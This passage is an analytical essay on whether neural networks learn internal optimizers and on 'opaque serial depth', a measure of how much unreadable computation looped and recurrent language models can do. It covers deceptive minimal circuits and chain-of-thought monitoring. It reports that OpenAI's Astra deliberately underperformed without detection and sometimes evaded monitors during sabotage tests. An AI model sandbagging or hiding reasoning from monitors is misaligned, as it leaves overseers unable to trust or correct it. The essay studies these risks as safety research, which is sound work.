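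In the maze example, a route of 200 moves takes 400 bits to store. Marking squares reaches the exit after 200 rounds, so if each round takes one layer, the network needs 200 copies of the rule, which take 200,000 bits. Longer mazes don't help the optimizer, because each extra move adds 2 bits to the stored route and 1,000 bits to the network. The objection therefore defeats the claim that one long maze could be enough.

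It is less effective when training includes many mazes. The table shows the bits needed if every maze has a route of 200 moves.

| Mazes in training | Stored routes | Rule in a loop | Rule in 200 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |

Search is the shorter solution from the third maze on in a looped network, but only after 500 mazes in a network with separate layers. Past that point, it has the same kind of advantage in both. Separate layers therefore require more varied training data before an optimizer is the compact solution, but a language model's training text is extremely varied.

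The post says the 2019 paper made a critical oversight by not addressing the need for separate copies, which is only partly fair. Hubinger and colleagues did not discuss what unrolling a loop into layers requires, but they wrote that recurrent networks seem more likely to produce mesa-optimizers and that weight-sharing strengthens the preference for simple solutions. They also noted that evolution has to build a brain from a much smaller set of instructions in DNA, which favors compact methods, while deep learning selects the weights directly.

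### Can separate layers learn the same step?

The post also argues that gradient descent is unlikely to find such copies. For each weight, training calculates whether a small change would lower the loss if all the other weights stayed the same. Nothing in this calculation pushes one layer to match another, so according to the post, it would be a big coincidence if many layers learned the same step.

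Trained regression networks with five and twelve separate layers nonetheless closely followed a variant of gradient descent, with one step per layer. The post's author initially withdrew the argument because of a paper on learned gradient descent, then reinstated it, arguing that a strange variant had appeared in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems. The point about particular problems is sound, but "one-layer" leaves out the deeper networks, and only those test the claim about repeated steps.

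They probably succeed because each step is useful by itself. In the earlier problem with three examples, each of the first four layers cut the loss to about a quarter of its previous value. Training can therefore improve one layer before the others have improved. Each layer also does much the same task, reducing the smaller error left by the previous layer on the same examples, which favors similar layers.

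Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, can add to this effect. If a network has to change a number by 12, the penalty is 144 when one layer makes the whole change with a weight of 12, but 12 when twelve layers each contribute 1 with a weight of 1. This calculation assumes that the layers' contributions add up, but it shows that a penalty on large weights can favor many similar small steps.

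Search over actions is different because its parts depend on each other. A network needs ways to propose actions, predict their results, score those results and choose an action. It gains little from proposing alternatives if it can't yet compare them. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as reachability. Training can find an algorithm only if a path of small changes leads to it and performance improves more or less steadily along the way. They warn that much of an optimizer may have to be in place before it helps at all.

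The regression network that had to pair inputs with labels before it could take a gradient step is a small example of this difficulty. It learned both parts, but the dependence between them slowed learning. An algorithm with four or five parts that depend on each other could be much harder to learn.

### Which kind of simplicity does training favor?

Comparing bits of storage only matters if training favors short descriptions. Commenting on evhub's post, John Maxwell pointed out that people call a function "simple" when it has a short description, but also when it is smooth, so that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, while a random walk is smooth but takes a long description. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description.

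If training mainly favors smooth functions, the compactness argument is much weaker. Maxwell added that two sets of functions can both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals. He also suggested that compressing a model into one general method may be what creates an agent. A model that someone could compress in principle may still contain thousands of separate rules.

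His distinction also weakens the objection based on separate copies. Twelve identical layers can be described briefly by describing the first and saying the rest are the same. But their weights are still twelve separate sets of numbers, and ordinary training has no direct way to benefit from the shorter description.

The preference for simplicity also varies between networks. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed it by learning new activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network applies to its internal values. The study looked at four areas where the usual preference might hurt performance, including regression and algorithmic tasks, on the theory that they require sharp transitions. Choosing the best action also involves sharp transitions, because a tiny change in two actions' scores can reverse the choice. A preference for smooth functions could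 therefore make a network less likely to learn search, even where search has the shortest description.

### What changes in a looped model

A looped transformer stores a step once and can use it many times, like the program with a loop in the maze example. If optimizers are unlikely in ordinary networks because each step needs separate weights, they should be more likely in looped transformers.

Sharing the weights also removes the objection about coincidence, because every pass then uses the same step. The best shared step can be a gradient step, at least in the simple case covered by the theorem on looped linear attention.

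Hubinger and colleagues add that a recurrent network has more time to finish a computation because it passes information from one step to the next. They think this favors mesa-optimizers because it relaxes the limit set by having to produce an output. The same applies to a looped transformer only if the extra loops are useful, and in language models the gains have so far leveled off near the loop count used in training.

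Reusing layers makes every repeated procedure easier to implement, including counting, copying and following a list of facts from one to the next. A model's learned use of its loops is therefore only weak evidence that it has learned to optimize. Training can also discourage repetition, as it did when Kolokolov's model sometimes had to answer after a single pass.

### Optimizing in training or at run time

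Hubinger and colleagues' other main argument, which doesn't depend on compactness, is that good performance requires a certain amount of optimization power. Either the training process or the trained model can supply it. Training can tune a rule for each kind of situation in advance, or it can produce a model that works out what to do when the situation arises.

They describe the choice with a small mathematical model. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The model adds x bits of its own in each situation, and producing a model that can do so costs training f(x) bits. Whatever remains is spread over the N situations, so each one receives a total of

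(P − f(x))/N + x.

Raising x increases this total as long as the next bit of run-time optimization takes fewer than N bits away from training, where N is the number of situations. For example, if that bit takes 500 bits away from training, the total increases only when there are more than 500 situations. A model in a more varied environment should therefore do more optimization itself.

Depth and separate weights affect different parts of this formula. Without shared weights, f(x) keeps rising because training has to learn every step separately. In a looped model, f(x) rises for the first step and then stays almost flat. A fixed number of layers or loops also puts an upper limit on x, which Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote about computing power. A more varied environment can make it worthwhile to learn steps that take a lot of training, but it can't raise the upper limit.

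The regression experiments are consistent with this, since the trained layer matched gradient descent only when training included enough different tasks. But the formula makes the extreme assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. In practice, one heuristic can be useful in many situations, which makes tuning in advance more attractive than the formula implies.

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that heuristics worked better for most models, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. Chess and Go were exceptions, and the best programs for these games used a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. Building search into a system this way may reduce the benefit of learning a second search.

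### Search on a fixed budget

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that short descriptions are the wrong standard for modern networks. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and understand, and often accept that they run slowly. Training adjusts a computation whose size is fixed in advance. In the post's example, the network has 50 serial steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within that budget. Any computation used for search can't be used to run better heuristics.

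Its extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. The program is very short, but sorting ten different items takes more than 3.6 million shuffles on average. A fixed arrangement of comparisons can sort them in seven rounds, though it takes longer to describe. It would fit easily into a network with 50 layers, while bogosort would almost always run out of layers before the list was sorted.

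Fixed depth rules out search methods that need too many steps in sequence, but some methods need far fewer. In a maze with 400 open squares and a route of 200 moves, the marking rule would get less than halfway in 80 layers. Another method records which pairs of squares are one move apart, then combines these records to cover routes of up to two moves, then four, then eight and so on. After eight rounds, it covers routes of up to 256 moves. Each round takes about 64 million comparisons, compared with at most 1,600 for the marking rule. This method is impossible in chess, which has far too many positions to list in pairs.

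Much of the disagreement in the discussion under the post was about what counts as search. The post uses the word only for a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best. Its author would not call a network very search-like if it took five gradient steps over a billion parameters, because most of the optimization would have gone into the starting point and the error signal. A commenter defined search more broadly, as any general method that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a good solution. Gradient descent fits that definition even when it considers few candidates.

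The same dispute arose over game-playing systems. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, examines tens of thousands of positions before each move with its hand-written tree search. Its network can also choose a move without that search, but it learned to do so by imitating the search's results. The post's author was unsure whether this network searches internally, while another commenter, using the broader definition, was certain that it does. The author thought it very unlikely that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, evaluates many possibilities before acting.

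The narrower definition fits the argument about limited computation better, but the broader one matters more for safety. This is because a model that reliably finds effective plans for a bad goal is dangerous no matter how few alternatives it considers.

### Would limiting computation keep a model safe?

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on computation time to discourage mesa-optimizers, since training would do more of the computation in advance. They speculated that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates in which signals only move forward, so, like a transformer without loops, it needs a new copy of any step it repeats.

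Choosing the fastest model might exclude deceptive ones, which behave well during training only so that they can pursue a different goal later. A deceptive model would have to keep spending time on checking whether training is over, while a model that simply does the task can skip that check.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even the smallest circuit for a task can run a deceptive model when the fastest way to solve the task is to learn. Suppose the task is to classify an image according to training data supplied with it. If there are enough different datasets, the smallest circuit might train a model on the data it receives and then run that model. The circuit wastes no computation, but the model it finds may not be the fastest one for its task, so that model may be deceptive.

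The formal argument assumes that this happens on at least one task in a set of N. If Jᵢ(π) is the average reward that circuit π earns on task i, a combined task that begins by choosing one of the N at random gives it an average reward of

J(π) = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ(π).

A circuit therefore reaches a required average on the separate tasks exactly when it reaches the same score on the combined task, so the smallest circuit that does this is the same in both cases. That circuit still produces the deceptive model when the bad task comes up, which means the combined task is a single task whose smallest solution behaves deceptively.

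The algebra is simple, and the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. One commenter observed that the proof doesn't rely on the circuit performing search or on any property of deception. Another asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy instead of storing the right one. The post's answer is that a table of stored answers grows with every new problem, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. The second commenter still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of good heuristics.

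The critic's objection is stronger when only depth is limited. A circuit can choose among about a million stored answers with 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row, so a huge lookup table can be very shallow. The table needs a very large number of gates, but a depth limit doesn't restrict how many there are. The argument for learning is stronger when size is also limited, as it is in a real network with a fixed number of weights.

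The regression networks learned a method instead of storing answers, which supports one of the two assumptions on a small scale. They offer no support for the other assumption, that the inner model will be deceptive, because their inner model is only a linear rule. A model capable of deception would presumably have to be much larger, and training a deep inner network during one forward pass can take dozens of layers for each training step.

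Limits on computation could even make a model's goals worse. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* notes that a preference for simple, fast solutions also favors simple, fast substitutes for the intended objective. In the maze with red doors, checking for red may take less computation than recognizing a door. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* concludes that a time penalty can't be the whole solution, but leaves open whether it could be part of one.

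### Fitting a rule and choosing an action

Both a regression network and a planner can be mesa-optimizers under the 2019 definition, but they have to solve very different problems within a fixed depth. In regression, the labels are in the input, so the network can calculate its error directly and use it to determine which direction to change the rule. A planner has to predict an action's outcome before it can score the action, and when actions are discrete, one action's score may be little help in choosing which to try next.

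If predicting and scoring the result of a plan takes ten layers, an 80-layer network can do it only eight times in sequence. It can evaluate several plans in parallel each time, but it has few chances to use the results to improve the next plans. So we can't use counts of gradient steps per layer in regression networks to estimate how much planning a network of the same depth could do.

The goals also differ, because the objective a regression network optimizes internally is close to its training objective. Finding gradient descent in such a network shows that training can produce an internal optimizer, but gives little evidence about whether training would produce one that chooses actions for an unintended goal.

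Forum posters have doubted even the claim that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. *Gradient descent in activation space* says the claim would be important if true, because it would mean that someone had found an accidental mesa-optimizer in use. Its author read two papers on the subject and found both disappointing.

Training on human text could still lead language models to learn something closer to planning. Much of that text comes from people who pursue goals, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior may require a process similar to human judgment. A model that can reason about how people optimize might then use the same machinery for its own optimization. In an ordinary model, any part of this process that runs within one forward pass still has to fit into a fixed number of layers.

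## How much does recurrence raise the depth of models in use?

Running a model's whole stack of layers twice doubles its longest chain of hidden computation, and running it 32 times makes the chain 32 times as long. Written reasoning doesn't lengthen this chain, because people can read every token. The largest increases come from designs that pass hidden states from one token to the next, because the chain then grows with the length of the text.

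Anyone can calculate this depth for an open model. For closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, outsiders depend on press reports and brief statements by the developer.

### The longest hidden chain

Counting layers is a poor way to compare different designs, since engineers don't agree on what makes up a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a computation into gates, each doing one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that must happen in sequence.

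Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but only three rounds. The first round adds four pairs, the second adds the four results in two pairs, and the third adds the remaining two sums. In general, a sum of n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit, within a size limit, that computes the same function. Without the limit, a huge table of stored answers would make every function shallow. Nobody can search all possible circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds, each calculated from one suitable circuit. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

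Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation without passing through a point that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, a layer takes input only from lower layers, at the current token and earlier ones. Information can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but it can return to the bottom only as a written token. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run a chain of 60,000 layers, but the chain passes through a readable token at least once every 60 layers.

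A looped transformer feeds the vectors that leave its shared block straight back into the block, with no readable output between passes. Each pass therefore adds the block's full depth to the chain of hidden computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect depth to planning through a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. If some widely believed conjectures hold, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size cannot solve Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions with uncertain results. This suggests that a network with limited depth would struggle to plan much in one forward pass. But the result is about how depth has to grow as problems get larger, so we can't tell from it how much planning fits into a depth of 5,000.

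### A formula for NLS depth

The result of a depth calculation depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, propose a specific rule and call the resulting measure NLS depth (short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth"). Under their rule, a model's output resets the count if it meets three conditions:

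- Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people understand at this point, such as text, code or images.
- The output cannot contain anything else, such as raw vectors or newly invented tokens.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat these tokens as a different type of data.

A developer can check these conditions before training starts, so the measure is useful for deciding what to build. But written reasoning still resets the count even if it turns into gibberish during later training. NLS depth therefore measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, not whether its written reasoning is clear or honest.

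For a standard transformer, the measure is roughly

NLS depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in a token's vector, and S is the number of tokens in the context. Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer computes four sums whose length grows with d and one over all the tokens in the context. The remaining 17 covers shorter sums and simple operations.

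A model might have 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries and a context of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the vector length and context length are 12 and 17, so each layer has a depth of 48 + 17 + 17 = 82.

| Passes through all 60 layers | Layer applications | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4,920 |
| 2 | 120 | 9,840 |
| 4 | 240 | 19,680 |
| 32 | 1,920 | 157,440 |

The number of layer applications affects depth far more than anything else in the formula. Doubling the width of the vectors adds only 240 to the depth of a single pass, and doubling the context adds 60.

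The approximation works well for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 entries and a context of 32,768 tokens. It gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 from a detailed count by Sheffield and colleagues. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model because they allow fewer kinds of gates, so figures on the two scales are not comparable.

No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The example model exceeds 17,000 with four loops, and with 32 loops its depth is more than nine times 17,000.

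Many looped models repeat only a few middle layers, which adds much less depth. Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model described earlier, repeats only four layers, so its 32 loops bring it to 132 layer applications. At a depth of 82 per layer, its total depth would be about 10,800. Estimating a looped model's depth therefore requires both the loop count and the number of layers in the repeated block.

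Running a whole stack just twice doubles its depth, which is a large change by historical standards. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and active parameters grow with its square root, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year. At that rate, depth takes almost three and a half years to double and about 17 years to grow 32-fold.

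### An upper limit on serial work

NLS depth limits how much serial work a model can hide, but it doesn't measure how much of that work is optimization. A layer that copies a label or recalls a fact has the same depth as one that takes a gradient step. The evidence that language models optimize layer by layer is also weak.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, shows that NLS depth can be a poor measure of useful computation. Each layer runs a repeated normalization procedure twice, with a depth of about 100 each time, for a total of about 12,200. This is most of the model's NLS depth, yet each run works on 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't plan or search for anything. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high score as a flaw in their definition. The longest path that avoids these procedures is 25% shorter.

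Depth also does not measure parallel work, which can add optimization power when a network compares many candidates at once. Sheffield and colleagues suggest separately tracking the total computation in any group of models that exchange unreadable states. Such a group could do far more hidden work than a single model, even if its longest chain of computation were no deeper.

### Reading the states between steps

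The same model can count as shallow or very deep, depending on whether people can read its intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google, starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and an additional vector for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary model with the same underlying transformer.

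| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

These figures use Google DeepMind's scale, so they can't be compared with Redwood's ceiling of 17,000. The largest figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which makes the chain about a third as long.

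Each additional vector is an average of token vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. To test whether these averages carried anything else important, the researchers kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Neither restriction hurt performance on tests of programming, mathematics and science.

The researchers then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Those that passed the probability threshold were mostly the final token at that position, a similar one, or a token that ended up nearby. Many of the top eight tokens were hard to interpret, because a model that is confident in its first choice ranks the others almost arbitrarily.

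This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma mostly passes along guesses about its wording. Engels and colleagues caution that the result depends on how Google built and trained this model, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make such states harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as high-depth because they doubt that tools for interpreting hidden states can replace readable reasoning, especially in larger models.

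People can also decode the state of some looped models after each loop. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* described trying this with the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model. For more than 95% of tokens, the output was the same after every loop. A monitor could concentrate on the rest, but many of the changes affected only the phrasing, and seeing that a token changed doesn't explain why. A single token per loop is also much less informative than a written chain of reasoning.

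### Press reports about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) relayed the report in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* and wrote that OpenAI loops only part of the model. According to the LessWrong post, The Information compared the design to Huginn's and said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

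Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This gives a bound on depth but doesn't show whether Astra has loops.

Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. That would confirm that Astra has loops, but the remarks he quotes directly don't say so. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, thought The Information might have misunderstood the method or meant another technique. Sheffield and colleagues, writing after Astra's release, still attribute the claim to press reports. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later.

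Even if his statement is accurate, its significance depends on which models Astra is compared with. GPT-4 came out about three and a half years before Astra. Growing by a factor of 1.22 a year, depth would have doubled in that time, so a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would be on trend. However, Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced.

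The LessWrong post guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. A limit on total depth doesn't determine the number of loops, because 120 layer applications could come from 60 layers used twice or 30 layers used four times.

The effect of doubling depth is also uncertain. In a study the author took part in, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling in the length of tasks that models complete without written reasoning, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that relationship held, twice as many layers would mean tasks about six times as long. But the author warns that other differences between the models may have affected the result and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. The post also cites Joey Yudelson's estimate of a much smaller effect, in which a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors.

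### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's technical documentation describes the drop in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

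Other findings were more favorable. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behavior about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

The overview does not mention architecture as a cause. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important factor. This only weakly supports depth as a cause, because a model can learn to leave information out of its written reasoning without becoming deeper. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Comparing looped and ordinary versions of the same model after identical training would help separate the causes, but outsiders can't make this comparison for Astra.

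### Is a loop different from extra layers?

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the press report was correct, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Several other experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

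Raschka was less concerned, because repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do and don't suppress the written reasoning. A model with more passes may need to write less, but the same is true of a larger model without loops. The LessWrong post similarly finds no reason why 32 layers used twice should be harder to monitor than 64 layers used once. It suggests they might be slightly easier to monitor, because shared weights restrict what the model can compute.

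This argument is convincing for two finished models of the same depth, but it doesn't cover how easily a developer can increase the depth later. A developer has to train an ordinary model with all its layers in place, but could train a looped model with a few loops and then raise the number with a little further training, or perhaps none. That possibility is the author's main concern.

So far, larger published models have used fewer loops, down from an average of 32 in Huginn to two in a later 20-billion-parameter model. Running a model for more loops than it was trained with has also brought little benefit. Both findings make a rapid move to hundreds of loops less likely, though a company could still find a way to train large models that benefit from that many.

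### Recurrence across tokens

Repeating layers within one token multiplies opaque depth by a fixed factor, while passing hidden states from one token to the next can increase it with every token the model writes.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, propose a design that does this. After an ordinary model chooses a token, it discards the top layer's state and starts the next pass from the token alone. Their model combines the two:

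input_t = (W_H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t).

h_{t−1} is the top-layer state from the previous step, e_t is the vector for the token just chosen, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each entry of the second term into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the old state gets through.

Wang and colleagues say that this doesn't increase the order of the total depth, since writing T tokens with L layers already takes about T × L layers in sequence. That's correct, but an ordinary model's chain has to pass through the written tokens, while this design adds a hidden path beside them. In the 60-layer example, 1,000 tokens would lengthen the longest hidden chain from 4,920 to about 4.9 million, nearly 290 times Redwood's ceiling for open models.

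The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. With feedback, these models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the work had moved into hidden states, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Processing a whole training text one token at a time would be very slow, so the researchers process all positions together in several passes. Each pass receives the previous pass's top-layer states, shifted one position to the right. With k passes, training covers a hidden state's effect over only k − 1 token steps.

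Three quarters of the training batches used one pass, and most of the rest used two. When training used at most two passes, the feedback became unstable if it ran for more than two. When 3% of batches used three passes, the loss stayed flat for at least 30 passes.

Training therefore directly rewards the model for carrying hidden information across at most two tokens. A learned rule for passing information along might still work over longer distances. The design allows a depth of 4.9 million, but no one has found a computation that deep in the model.

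*Full-bandwidth Transformer* introduces feedback late in training, and *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds it to language models that have already been trained. The second method trains with six passes and backpropagates through only the last two. The fixed point of these passes is the exact token-by-token computation that the model runs when it generates text. When trained with fewer passes, the model did well at that number but got worse as it approached the fixed point, much like the looped models that failed when they ran for longer.

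Recurrence may also lead developers to use fewer layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares small models trained on about a billion tokens, with roughly equal computation per token. When states could pass between tokens, the preferred designs had fewer layers in sequence and did more work in parallel. A developer could therefore reduce the number of layers while greatly increasing opaque depth.

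### Sharing a cache between loops

A looped model can also gain depth across tokens through its key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. In the LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, MBaert (2026) points to a memory-saving option described for Huginn that lets several loops share the same place in the cache.

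Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has only five cache slots, so the sixth loop overwrites the slot used by the first. In its first loop on the next token, the model reads the state left by the previous token's sixth loop and builds on it. This repeats at every token, making the hidden chain of computation about five loops longer each time. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, even though the model ran only ten loops on each token and the written tokens could be meaningless filler.

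Sheffield and colleagues agree that this kind of sharing makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Pachocki's statement about Astra is therefore ambiguous, because he didn't specify whether OpenAI measured depth for one token or for a whole response.

MBaert tested several OpenAI models on long chains of arithmetic, telling them to work out the intermediate results while reading the problem and answer with only a number. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the answer with statistical shortcuts, so MBaert designed harder versions to block the most obvious shortcuts. On these, Astra still led the other models by a factor of about three.

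The result is striking, but it doesn't show what Astra's architecture is, because better training or more efficient use of the same layers could also explain it. MBaert acknowledges that the original result proves nothing by itself. One commenter replied that if Astra did share its cache this way, OpenAI's public statements would be close to lies.

### Practical limits on the loop count

Even if a model can run any number of loops, it has to run them one after another. If one pass through the 60-layer model takes 20 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. With 32 passes per token, the same answer takes almost 11 minutes.

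Recurrence increases computation by the same factor as depth. Running 32 loops on one token takes roughly as much computation as writing 32 tokens with one loop each, and the model can still use the written tokens later. Extra loops are therefore worthwhile only if they improve the answer more than extra writing would. Sheffield and colleagues note that developers have so far increased serial computation mostly through longer written reasoning.

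Looping also uses more memory, because a looped model normally stores separate keys and values for each loop. Sharing cache slots saves memory but can create the hidden path between tokens.

Delay and extra computation limit recurrence across tokens much less. The feedback in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* adds less than 1% to the computation for each token, and the hidden chain grows as the model writes its usual output. The main limit is therefore how much text the model may produce.

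The developer also sets a maximum loop count, which may be much higher than the model normally uses, as with DiffusionGemma's maximum of 48 steps. Sheffield and colleagues expect the highest depth used in practice to be the most important measure to track, but say the highest depth a model could readily reach while still performing well could also be informative. The second measure would show how deep a company could make the model run by changing a setting.

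Users can't check either figure for a closed model. Redwood Research has proposed that companies show outside experts the unredacted results of experiments on how architecture affects monitoring, and let those experts run their own experiments. The reviews would happen about every six months and cover internal prototypes near the frontier, so outsiders could learn of a large increase in depth before the company released the model.
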